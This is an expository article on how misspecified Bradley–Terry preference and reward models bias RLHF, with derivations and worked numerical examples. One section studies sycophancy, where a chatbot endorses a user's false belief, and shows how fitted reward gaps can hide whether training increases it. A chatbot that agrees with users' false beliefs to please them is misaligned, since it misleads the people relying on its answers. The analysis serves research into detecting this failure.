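# Bias from Misspecified Preference and Reward Models

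## What a preference model assumes about the person giving feedback

A preference model is a formula for the probability that a person prefers one thing to another. Researchers developed early versions in the 1920s to rate chess players and measure sensations. Chatbot developers now use the same formulas in training. People compare pairs of responses, the preference model turns the comparisons into a numerical score for each response, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Fitting the model requires an assumption about how people choose. When that assumption has the wrong form, no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. Statisticians call this misspecification, and collecting more data does not remove the error it causes.

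A single comparison is enough to show how much the modeller has to add. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take one from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of chatbot responses. The prompt asked who the South African president was. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's response. (A rater here is any person, or any model standing in for one, whose judgements or choices serve as feedback.)

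The dataset records which response the rater preferred, but not why. The reason could have been the correct name, the warning, or just the fuller sentence. A single choice also doesn't show how strong the preference was, since the same rater might pick GPT-4's response 99 times in 100 or only 55.

To get a score out of this, the modeller supposes that each response has a hidden number, its reward, and that the rater's choice depends on the responses only through the gap between their rewards. A curve then converts the gap into a probability of choosing one response over the other. That curve is the link function. The most common choice is the logistic curve, which gives the Bradley–Terry model:

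$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards. If A's reward exceeds B's by 1, then $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37 and the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. The formula also runs backwards: if raters choose A in 73 comparisons out of 100, the estimated gap is log(73/27), almost exactly 1.

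### Where the formula comes from

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that an observer shown the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions will not always rank them the same way. He proposed that the impression each specimen makes varies between occasions, and that the observer picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. The more often the ranking reverses, the closer together the two specimens must lie on the observer's scale. Thurstone assumed that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution and, in Case V, the simplest version of his model, that every specimen fluctuates by the same amount.

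Hidden value plus noise is what later writers call random utility. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out that one change of noise turns it into the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the rater perceives A's value as $r_A$ plus a random error and B's as $r_B$ plus another, independent error, both from the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of an error below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. To find the probability that A comes out ahead, take each value $x$ that A's perceived value might have, multiply its density by the chance that B's falls below it, and add up:

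$$\int e^{r_A-x}\exp(-e^{r_A-x})\,\exp(-e^{r_B-x})\,dx=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts a rationale from 1967 for assuming Gumbel noise. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, its noise is close to normal, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is the largest of those stimuli, its noise takes an extreme-value form such as the Gumbel, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. It is hard to say which case describes someone reading two paragraphs about South African politics, and most people who use the logistic curve choose it for convenience.

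Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry reached the formula above without assuming noise. In 1952 they gave each item a positive "worth" and set the probability of choosing one item over another to the first item's share of the pair's combined worth. Setting worth equal to $e^r$ gives the formula. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, calls this step a heuristic extension of the ordinary two-outcome case and says that his interest came from taste tests, where there is no natural measuring scale and tasters tire quickly. He and Terry had rediscovered a model that Ernst Zermelo published for chess in the late 1920s.

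The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the Bradley–Terry formula in 1959 from the axiom that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing A and B stays the same whatever other options are on the menu. Under this axiom, the probability of choosing an item is its worth divided by the total worth of all items on the menu, which gives Bradley–Terry when there are two items. The same pairwise model can therefore come from either Gumbel noise or Luce's axiom, and a good fit on pairs is no evidence that the axiom holds for menus of three.

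### Estimating the rewards

The standard way to estimate the rewards is maximum likelihood: choose the rewards under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. For $n$ comparisons, with $r_w$ the reward of the preferred response and $r_l$ the reward of the other, this means maximising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}}$$

Adding logarithms in this way treats the comparisons as independent of each other.

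Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of one product, with 372 comparisons in all. Tasters preferred version 2 to version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%. The maximum-likelihood worths for versions 1 to 4, scaled to sum to 1, are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. Under the model, version 2 should beat version 1 in 83% of comparisons, and version 3 should beat version 4 in 62%, though nobody compared versions 3 and 4 directly. The 62% comes from how those two versions did against versions 1 and 2, plus the assumption that a single number per version determines the probabilities in every comparison.

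Chatbot developers rely on this kind of inference far more than Bradley did. Their reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. They fit it with the same likelihood, then use it to score responses that no rater has seen.

What maximum likelihood aims at becomes clearer with one more quantity, the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which measures how badly one probability distribution $Q$ predicts data drawn from another, $P$:

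$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If raters choose A 73% of the time and a model predicts 50%, the divergence is 0.73 log(0.73/0.5) + 0.27 log(0.27/0.5), about 0.11. As the number of comparisons grows, maximising the likelihood becomes equivalent to minimising the average divergence between the raters' true choice probabilities and the model's. This average can reach zero only if the model is correctly specified. When the model is misspecified, maximum likelihood still converges to the parameter value with the smallest average divergence, called the pseudo-true value.

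### How the rewards shape the chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, has two stages. In the first, the developer fits a reward model to comparisons. In the second, the developer trains the chatbot's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it produces each possible response to a prompt, so that its responses earn high reward. Training on reward alone invites trouble, because the policy can drift towards odd responses that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before preference training. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$, the goal is to maximise

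$$\text{average of } r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy's probability for each response is the reference policy's probability times the exponential of reward over $\beta$, divided by a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO) solves this formula for the reward in terms of the policy, which allows the policy to be fitted to comparisons in one step.

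Because of the exponential, small errors in reward can change the trained policy a lot. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 1, the trained policy favours the higher-reward response by 2.7 to 1 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.2 in the estimated gap multiplies the odds by more than 7. Liu and colleagues list this dependence on the reward model among the main weaknesses of the two-stage method. In practice, training only approximates the exact solution, so the effect may well be smaller.

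### Noise, small samples, non-identifiability and misspecification

People often blame a reward model's poor performance on "noisy data", a phrase that covers at least four different problems. More data solves only some of them.

| Problem | Example | Effect of unlimited further data of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | A rater sees the same two responses a week apart and picks A once and B once | The noise averages out |
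| Too little data | A has won all three of its comparisons, so its maximum-likelihood reward is infinite | The estimate becomes finite and then accurate |
| Non-identifiability | Adding 5 to every reward leaves every choice probability unchanged | None: the level of the rewards stays undetermined |
| Misspecification | Raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 70 to 30 | The estimate settles, ever more firmly, on a wrong answer |

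Noise is the least worrying of these, and the method depends on it. Thurstone's scale bases the distance between two responses on how often people reverse their preference between them, so a perfectly consistent rater would reveal only the order of the responses.

The infinite reward is an artifact of a small sample. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for avoiding it, which dates from 1957. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, at least one item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. Until the data satisfy that condition, a modeller can keep the estimates finite by penalizing large rewards.

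A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. Comparisons identify the differences between rewards but not their levels. Often this does no harm, and the modeller fixes one reward at zero. It does matter when no chain of comparisons links two sets of items, because the data then don't determine how one set's rewards relate to the other's. Chatbot data have this structure by design. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt would leave every choice probability unchanged. The policy formula is unaffected because $Z(x)$ absorbs the constant, but a developer has much weaker grounds for treating a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another as a difference in quality.

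No three reward values can reproduce the cycle in the last row, where raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If raters see the three pairs equally often, each response wins exactly half of its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. After a million comparisons, the standard errors will be tiny and the prediction will still be 50%. A narrow confidence interval therefore doesn't show that the prediction is accurate. It measures how much the estimate would change with a fresh sample, and a misspecified model can give the same wrong estimate every time.

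### The assumptions that can fail

The shape of the link function is the most visible assumption, but perhaps not the most dangerous. According to Hamilton and colleagues, Thurstone's normal curve and the logistic curve usually produce very similar fits. This is reassuring about the choice between them, but much less so about raters whose behaviour follows neither curve.

The next assumption is that all raters share one reward. Thurstone built his law for a single observer and was cautious about extending it to groups, which he thought safe if the group was not "split in some curious way". Bradley and Terry reported such a split in 1952. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, with each diet appearing in ten comparisons per judge. The first judge chose diet 1 once, while the second chose it seven times. When the results are pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their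 20 comparisons, which looks close to indifference, although neither judge was indifferent. The samples are tiny, but such a split would be no easier to see in pooled totals from a thousand judges.

A preference model also assumes that raters judge the same attribute in every comparison. Thurstone's first requirement was to specify that attribute, which could be weight, excellence or anything else that items can have more or less of. "Which response do you prefer?" doesn't specify one, as the South African example shows, and raters may choose different attributes from one pair to the next. Bradley reports that the model usually fitted his food and consumer data well. When it didn't, he often found that some items had a characteristic the others lacked, which may have influenced judgements of pairs that included those items.

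The range of options matters too, because of Luce's axiom. The standard counterexample is a commuter who splits evenly between driving and taking a red bus. If a blue bus is added, identical except for its paint, the axiom keeps the car and the red bus equally likely, so driving falls from a half to a third. A real commuter would presumably still drive half the time. Two near-identical drafts in a list of responses to be ranked create the same problem. Inferring rewards from a choice among many options, rather than two, also requires knowing what the options were, which Zeng and colleagues name as a limitation.

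The last assumption concerns which reward functions the model can express. A simple reward model computes a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response. If those features measure length and tone but not factual accuracy, no choice of weights will distinguish "Jacob Zuma" from "Cyril Ramaphosa" in two otherwise identical sentences, whatever the raters preferred. Large neural networks loosen this limit considerably, but they are still restricted to one score per response. Fang and colleagues quantify that restriction. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities among $n$ items, but a Bradley–Terry model has only $n-1$ free parameters to match them. For 100 responses to one prompt, the model has 99 parameters to match 4,950 probabilities.

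## What a wrong model learns from unlimited data

A Bradley–Terry model of 100 responses has 99 free parameters to fit 4,950 pairwise probabilities, so it will usually get some of them wrong. With unlimited data, these errors don't depend on chance. The fitted rewards can be calculated from the raters' true choice probabilities and how often each pair of responses comes up.

### The limit of maximum likelihood

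The classical proofs that maximum likelihood finds the right answer assume that the model contains it. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, dropped that assumption and showed that, under fairly general conditions, the estimate still settles on a meaningful value as the data grow. He credits two earlier statisticians, Berk and Huber, with raising the question of whether it would.

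The argument is short. Let $g$ be the true distribution of the data and $f_\theta$ the model's distribution at parameter setting $\theta$. By the law of large numbers, the average log-likelihood of $n$ observations approaches its expected value under $g$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\log f_\theta(x_i)\;\longrightarrow\;E_g[\log f_\theta(x)]\;=\;E_g[\log g(x)]-D_{KL}(g\,\|\,f_\theta)$$

The term $E_g[\log g(x)]$ doesn't contain $\theta$. The setting with the highest expected log-likelihood is therefore the setting with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and this is the pseudo-true value:

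$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta D_{KL}(g\,\|\,f_\theta)$$

If the model contains $g$, then $\theta^*$ is the true parameter. Otherwise, it is the best approximation to the truth within the assumed model, according to Geyer's lecture notes on this theory, *5601 Notes* (2003).

"Best" here means best by KL divergence, which scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A developer may care about something else, such as ranking responses correctly, and another parameter setting could do better on that. White also notes that the estimate may or may not be right about a particular quantity of interest, so a misspecified model can get some quantities exactly right, which for Bradley–Terry are the win totals.

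The likelihood used to fit a preference model covers only which response wins, given the pair shown. Vuong's *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* extends White's result to conditional likelihoods like this one. The modeller doesn't have to model how pairs are chosen for comparison, but when the preference model is wrong, the choice of pairs still affects what the estimate converges to.

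### When Bradley–Terry can represent the data

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work this out for comparisons without supposing that rewards exist. They treat a dataset as a collection of triplets, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. For a given prompt, write $q_{ij}$ for the share of triplets in which response $i$ is the preferred one and response $j$ the rejected one. The probability that raters prefer $i$ to $j$ is then

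$$\omega_{ij}=\frac{q_{ij}}{q_{ij}+q_{ji}}$$

A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce these probabilities exactly if and only if there are positive numbers $h_i$ such that

$$\frac{q_{ij}}{q_{ji}}=\frac{h_i}{h_j}$$

for every pair that occurs in the data. The left side is the odds of $i$ beating $j$. The condition requires those odds to split into one number for each response, and the logarithm of that number is the reward.

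The $h$'s cancel around any loop of responses, so the odds of A over B, times the odds of B over C, times the odds of C over A, must equal 1. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. Both odds are 1.5, so A has to beat C at odds of 2.25, or 69% of the time. Raters who prefer A to C 60% of the time violate this condition, as do raters who prefer A 90% of the time, even though both groups rank the responses in a sensible order: A, B, C. Cycles, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, are the easiest violation to notice but may well not be the most common.

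Pukdee and colleagues connect the condition to how a dataset is generated. Suppose that for each prompt, one process supplies the preferred response and another independently supplies the rejected one. The preferred response is A, B or C with probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rejected one with probability 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. "A preferred to B" then has probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and "B preferred to A" has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the odds of A over B are 2.5. The odds of B over C are also 2.5, and the odds of A over C are 0.25/0.04 = 6.25, exactly 2.5 squared. The odds always multiply this way when the two responses are drawn independently, and each response's reward is the log of its probability under the first process divided by its probability under the second (here 0.92, 0 and −0.92). A developer who draws preferred responses from a good model and, separately, rejected ones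 from a bad model therefore gets data that Bradley–Terry fits by construction.

The converse is weaker. If Bradley–Terry fits, some independent process would produce the same preference probabilities, but the actual data may not have come from such a process. Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly and compare two responses drawn at random. When the rejected response is excellent, the preferred one was probably excellent too, so the two are dependent. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence as a sign of possible misspecification, for instance when someone writes the preferred response by editing the rejected one. That seems a sensible warning, but their theorem doesn't make dependence a test for misspecification.

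### Why comparison frequencies matter

When the condition fails, the fit goes to the pseudo-true value, and for comparisons the divergence takes a specific form. Take one pair, with true preference probability $\omega_{ij}$ and reward gap $r_i-r_j$, and write $\sigma$ for the logistic function. The average loss on that pair (minus the log-likelihood) is

$$-\omega_{ij}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j)-(1-\omega_{ij})\log\bigl(1-\sigma(r_i-r_j)\bigr)$$

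This equals the entropy of the rater's choice, which no reward can change, plus the KL divergence between the true probability and the predicted one. Adding up over pairs gives the decomposition that Pukdee and colleagues prove:

$$\text{loss}(r)=C+Z\sum_{\text{pairs}}w_{ij}\,D_{KL}\bigl(\omega_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\bigr)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the pair's comparison frequency, its share of all comparisons between different responses. $C$ and $Z$ are constants that don't depend on the rewards.

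If Bradley–Terry is correct, a single set of rewards brings every divergence to zero. The weights therefore don't affect the target, and showing a pair more often only makes the estimate more precise. If Bradley–Terry is wrong, some divergences stay positive, and the weights determine how the error is distributed across pairs. Errors on pairs that raters seldom see add very little to the weighted sum.

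Pukdee and colleagues checked the theory on synthetic data with 16 items and a small neural network as the reward model. They generated one set of preferences from a Bradley–Terry model. For a second set, they altered the probabilities so that no Bradley–Terry model could match them, but kept the pseudo-true rewards the same. They increased the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072.

| | Typical error in rewards, relative to the pseudo-true value | Average error in predicted probabilities |
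|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry correct | 0.24 falling to 0.10 | 6.9 points falling to 2.8 |
| Bradley–Terry wrong | 0.25 falling to 0.07 | 10.2 points falling to 6.6 |

The misspecified model's rewards converged at least as well as the correct model's, but its predictions stayed much worse. Some of its remaining 6.6 points of error is presumably estimation error, since the correct model was still off by 2.8 points at the largest sample.

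The same thing happens when the formula is right but the set of reward functions is too limited, as with a reward model whose features don't include factual accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues' error bound for that case has one part that shrinks as comparisons accumulate and another that doesn't, which depends on how far the best available reward function is from the right one.

### Predicted wins equal observed wins

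The rewards that minimise the loss have a simple property. Differentiating the loss on one pair with respect to the reward gap gives $\sigma(r_i-r_j)-\omega_{ij}$, the predicted probability minus the true one. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each response's reward must be zero, so for every response $i$

$$\sum_{j}w_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_{j}w_{ij}\,\omega_{ij}$$

The left side is the share of all comparisons that the model predicts response $i$ will win, and the right side is the share it actually wins. A fitted Bradley–Terry model therefore reproduces each response's total wins, whether or not the model is correct. In a finite dataset, the same equation holds with observed wins on the right. As long as enough comparisons connect the responses, only one set of rewards satisfies the equation, up to an added constant.

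The cancellation requires a logistic curve and a separate reward for each response. If the reward model instead computes a weighted sum of features, its predictions match the data on the average of each feature among winning responses. For example, if length is a feature, the model predicts the correct average length of winning responses, but its predicted win total for an individual response can be wrong.

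Suppose now that every pair comes up equally often. The weights drop out, and the right side becomes proportional to the response's Borda score, the share of its comparisons that it wins. If $i$ has a higher reward than $k$, the model gives $i$ a better chance than $k$ against every other response, and more than a 50% chance against $k$ itself. So $i$'s predicted wins exceed $k$'s, and because predicted wins equal actual wins, $i$'s Borda score is higher too. Equal rewards likewise imply equal Borda scores. Under balanced comparisons, then, the fitted order is exactly the order of the Borda scores, whatever the raters' preferences look like. (Borda scores are also a long-standing way of pooling the votes of people who disagree.)

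This order can conflict with a majority vote. Say raters prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 51% and B to C 90%. The Borda scores are 51% for A, 69.5% for B and 29.5% for C. The fit therefore ranks B above A, even though A wins most of its comparisons with both B and C.

When comparisons are unbalanced, a response's win rate no longer determines its rank, because the fit also accounts for the strength of its opponents. A response that wins 60% of its comparisons against strong opponents can rank above one that wins 80% against weak ones. This is an advantage of Bradley–Terry over counting wins, provided that the model correctly relates a response's results against one opponent to its results against another.

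### A cycle of three responses

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model, the odds around this loop must multiply to 1. Here they multiply to 1.5³, about 3.4, so no Bradley–Terry model can produce these win rates.

If the three pairs come up equally often, the fit gives all three responses the same reward, as it did for the 70–30 cycle earlier.

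Now suppose that the developer shows AB 100 times and the other two pairs 900 times each. The expected number of wins is:

- A: 60 against B and 360 against C, which makes 420 of 1,000
- B: 40 against A and 540 against C, which makes 580 of 1,000
- C: 360 against B and 540 against A, which makes 900 of 1,800

C wins exactly half of its comparisons, and A falls short of half by as much as B exceeds it. Fix C's reward at 0. By symmetry B has some reward $b$ and A has $-b$, which leaves one equation, for A's wins:

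$$100\,\sigma(-2b)+900\,\sigma(-b)=420$$

The left side is 421.1 at $b=0.29$ and 418.4 at $b=0.30$. The solution is about 0.294, so the rewards are roughly B = 0.29, C = 0 and A = −0.29.

| | Raters | Predicted, equal frequencies | Predicted, 100/900/900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 50% | 36% |
| B beats C | 60% | 50% | 57% |
| C beats A | 60% | 50% | 57% |

The raters' preferences haven't changed, but the model now predicts that A loses to B nearly two times in three, when in fact A wins three times in five. B's wins over C and C's wins over A are well documented, and in a Bradley–Terry model they imply that B beats A. The 100 comparisons pointing the other way are too few to offset this. If the developer had never asked raters to compare A and B, the model would have predicted that A wins 31% of the time.

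The winner also depends on which pair is rarely shown. B ranks first if the rare pair is AB, C if it is BC, and A if it is AC. A developer could therefore get any of the three results without changing any judgements.

The training loss doesn't reveal the problem either. With all rewards equal, the average loss is 0.693 per comparison. With the unequal design, it falls to 0.681, because the fit is now close on the 1,800 comparisons that involve C and badly wrong on only 100. The lowest loss any model could reach on these raters is 0.673, but a developer who sees only the training loss doesn't know it.

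Developers rarely plan how often each pair of responses is compared. They usually sample responses from the current policy, so pairs of likely responses are compared often and pairs of unlikely ones almost never. When the policy changes between rounds of data collection, these frequencies change too, and a misspecified reward model fitted to the new data can give different rewards even if the raters have not changed.

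One way to avoid this dependence is to change the target. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines scores as the rewards whose differences best fit the log-odds of all pairs in squared error, counting each pair once. For the cycle, this gives three equal rewards regardless of how often each pair is compared. If Bradley–Terry is correct, the method recovers the same rewards as maximum likelihood. However, it requires estimating the log-odds for every pair, including pairs that raters have hardly seen, and log-odds are unstable when one response wins nearly every comparison. Winning 98 of 100 comparisons gives log-odds of 3.9, and winning 99 of 100 gives 4.6.

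### When log-odds and fitted rewards disagree

That sensitivity to one-sided pairs is behind a counterexample in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). The paper examines when raters' preferences lead to a reward model that favours sycophancy, which here means endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed. It measures rater bias by taking pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects the user, and averaging the log-odds that raters prefer the one that agrees. If Bradley–Terry is correct, this average equals the average reward of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones. The counterexample shows that under misspecification the average log-odds and this difference in rewards can have opposite signs.

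There are four responses to one prompt. Responses $a$ and $b$ agree with the user's false belief, while $c$ and $d$ correct it. The reference policy produces them with probability 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and each pair's comparison frequency is proportional to the product of its two probabilities. Raters prefer $a$ to $b$ 49.1% of the time and $c$ to $d$ 5.6% of the time. The four pairs that mix the groups look like this:

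| Pair | Raters prefer the agreeing response | Log-odds | Weight | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $c$ | 41.4% | −0.35 | 12.5% | 40% |
| $a$ and $d$ | 12.6% | −1.94 | 4.2% | 50% |
| $b$ and $c$ | 35.6% | −0.59 | 62.5% | 47% |
| $b$ and $d$ | 98.0% | +3.89 | 20.8% | 58% |

The weighted average of the log-odds is +0.316, which points to a bias towards agreement. The fitted rewards are about −0.27 for $a$, 0.02 for $b$, 0.15 for $c$ and −0.28 for $d$. When averaged within each group, however, these rewards favour correction by 0.066.

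The reversal occurs because maximum likelihood matches wins rather than average log-odds. Adding the equations for $a$ and $b$ cancels the comparison between them, so the model must also reproduce the share of mixed comparisons that the agreeing responses win. That share is 48.4%, slightly under half, because raters prefer the correction in three of the four pairs. The average log-odds is positive only because of $b$ against $d$, since log-odds rise steeply at high win rates. Going from a 90% win rate to 98% adds 8 wins per 100 comparisons but raises the log-odds from 2.2 to 3.9.

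It isn't obvious which of the two numbers should be called the raters' bias, but the fitted one again depends on how often the raters saw each pair. If all six pairs came up equally often, the Borda scores would be 61.5% for $b$, 61.3% for $d$, 42.9% for $c$ and 34.4% for $a$. Response $c$, which had the highest reward, would drop to third, and $d$ would rise from last to second. Refitting the rewards and averaging them within the groups as before gives a gap of about 0.30 in favour of agreement.

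Shapira and colleagues prove that when optimisation is weak, the sign of the gap in average reward determines whether training makes the policy agree with the user more or less often. In their example, someone relying on the log-odds would expect sycophancy to rise, but it would fall slightly. If the labels of the two groups were swapped, the error would be dangerous, because the log-odds would look reassuring while training made the chatbot more sycophantic.

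They also give a bound on when a reversal can happen. Let $B$ be the average log-odds, let $\varepsilon$ be the model's average error in predicting mixed pairs, and suppose that all the true and predicted probabilities for those pairs lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Then

$$\text{gap in average reward}\;\geq\;B-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

The 98% pair requires $\delta=0.02$. With $B=0.316$, the bound then guarantees a positive gap only if the average error is below 0.6 percentage points, but the average error in the example is about 17 points. The bound is more useful when no pair is so one-sided. With $\delta=0.1$, it would guarantee a positive gap for an average error of up to 2.8 points.

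The example is extreme. Raters prefer $b$ to $d$ 98% of the time, $d$ to $c$ 94% and $c$ to $b$ 64%, so the odds around that loop multiply to about 1,500, whereas Bradley–Terry requires a product of 1. Real raters are unlikely to have preferences like these. The example proves that a reversal is possible but doesn't show how often one happens.

### Why a larger dataset makes the wrong answer look more certain

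For a single parameter, Geyer derives how the estimate $\hat\theta_n$ behaves in large samples under misspecification:

$$\hat\theta_n\;\approx\;\text{Normal}\!\left(\theta^*,\;\frac{V}{nJ^2}\right)$$

$V$ is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood for one observation, and $J$ is the average curvature, both taken at $\theta^*$. In a correct model, $V$ and $J$ are equal and the estimate's variance simplifies to $1/(nJ)$. Whether or not the model is correct, the number of observations $n$ appears only in the estimate's variance, so more data narrows the distribution but leaves its centre at $\theta^*$.

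In the three-response cycle with AB shown rarely, the 95% interval for the probability that A beats B would typically look like this:

| Total comparisons | Typical 95% interval | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 9% to 75% | 60% |
| 1,900 | 32% to 40% | 60% |
| 190,000 | 35.3% to 36.1% | 60% |

The interval in the top row is rough because the normal approximation is poor with so few comparisons. Still, it is the only one of the three that contains the true value, because it is wide enough to cover the bias.

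White showed that the standard tests are invalid under misspecification because they assume $V$ and $J$ are equal. Robust standard errors estimate the two separately, which corrects the width of the confidence interval but not its centre. Here, with 1,900 comparisons and pairs drawn at random, they only increase the standard error of the reward gap between A and B from 0.087 to 0.088.

In this example, a developer could notice the problem by counting, since A won about 60 of its 100 comparisons with B and the model predicts 36. Chatbot data seldom allow this check because most pairs of responses come up only once. A developer might instead see two large datasets that disagree. Suppose a second team collects 190,000 comparisons from the same raters but shows the three pairs equally often. Its interval for how often A beats B would run from about 49.7% to 50.3%, while the first team's runs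 from 35.3% to 36.1%. The true value, 60%, lies outside both.

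## Choosing how a reward gap becomes a choice probability

No set of rewards could explain the raters' choices in the three-response cycle. But a preference model can go wrong even when every response does have a reward, because the modeller must also choose a link function, which turns the gap between two rewards into a choice probability. If that function is wrong, the reward gaps estimated from the raters' choices will be wrong too.

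### Four curves and what they imply about raters

A link function determines how often raters pick the worse response at each reward gap. Under the logistic curve, the odds of a mistake fall by a factor of 2.7 for each extra unit of gap. Under the probit curve, which comes from Thurstone's normal noise, mistakes become rare much faster as the gap widens. A linear link sets the probability to 0.5 plus a multiple of the gap until it reaches 0 or 1, so raters never make mistakes beyond a certain gap. By contrast, if careless raters make 10% of answers coin flips, at least 5% of answers favour the worse response, however large the gap.

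The noise can come from disagreement between raters, even when each rater is consistent. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the logistic curve this way. Each rater adds a fixed personal bias to the true reward of each response, so the randomness comes from which rater the developer happens to ask. The curve then describes how widely opinions vary, and it isn't obvious why they should vary equally on every prompt.

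The table shows the reward gap a modeller would infer from the share of raters who prefer A to B. The logistic, probit and linear curves are scaled to have the same slope at a gap of zero. The last column assumes the attentive answers follow the logistic curve.

| Share preferring A | Logistic | Probit | Linear | Logistic with 10% coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
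| 75% | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.05 | 1.60 | 2.83 |
| 94% | 2.75 | 2.48 | 1.76 | 4.49 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.71 | 1.96 | impossible |

The choice of curve hardly matters for close pairs, but it matters a great deal when the choice is nearly certain. At a choice probability of 94%, the careless-rater curve implies a reward gap more than twice as large as the linear curve does. A modeller can't determine which curve is right from a dataset made up mostly of close pairs, but still needs a curve to score the pairs that aren't close.

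### Three responses and some careless raters

Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards 4, 2 and 0, and 10% of answers are coin flips. Attentive raters prefer A to B with probability $\sigma(2)$, or 88.1%, so the overall share of answers favoring A is 0.9 × 88.1% + 5% = 84.3%. The same calculation gives 84.3% for B over C and 93.4% for A over C.

A developer who doesn't know about the coin flips fits a Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair. By symmetry, the two neighbouring gaps have the same estimate $g$. Predicted wins must equal observed wins, so for A

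$$\sigma(g)+\sigma(2g)=0.843+0.934=1.777$$

which gives $g\approx 1.53$. The order is right, but each gap is 24% too small.

| Pair | True gap | Fitted gap | Raters | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1.53 | 84.3% | 82.2% |
| B and C | 2 | 1.53 | 84.3% | 82.2% |
| A and C | 4 | 3.05 | 93.4% | 95.5% |

The model is only about two points off on each pair, which would be easy to miss in real data. The pattern of the errors is more informative than their size: the model is too confident about the widest gap and not confident enough about the others. The fitted gaps also depend on how often each pair is compared, as they do for any misspecified model. The fitted gap between neighbours is 1.68 if raters compare only neighbours, and close to 1.32 if almost all comparisons are between A and C.

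Carelessness also limits how much worse one response can appear than another. Raters prefer a good response to a terrible one at most 95% of the time, so the gap that Bradley–Terry infers from comparing them directly can't exceed log(95/5), or 2.94. It infers a gap of 2.82 when the true gap is 5, and 2.94 when the true gap is 10. A developer who wanted the reward model to treat a dangerous response as far worse than a mediocre one would therefore learn little about the difference by comparing each with a good response.

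### When the order survives

The Bradley–Terry scores preserved the order of the true rewards in the example, and they do so whenever each response has its own freely fitted score, all pairs are compared equally often, and one increasing link function applies to every pair. A response with a higher true reward then has a better chance of winning against every opponent, so it has a higher Borda score. Bradley–Terry ranks responses by Borda score when comparisons are balanced, so its order matches the order of the true rewards.

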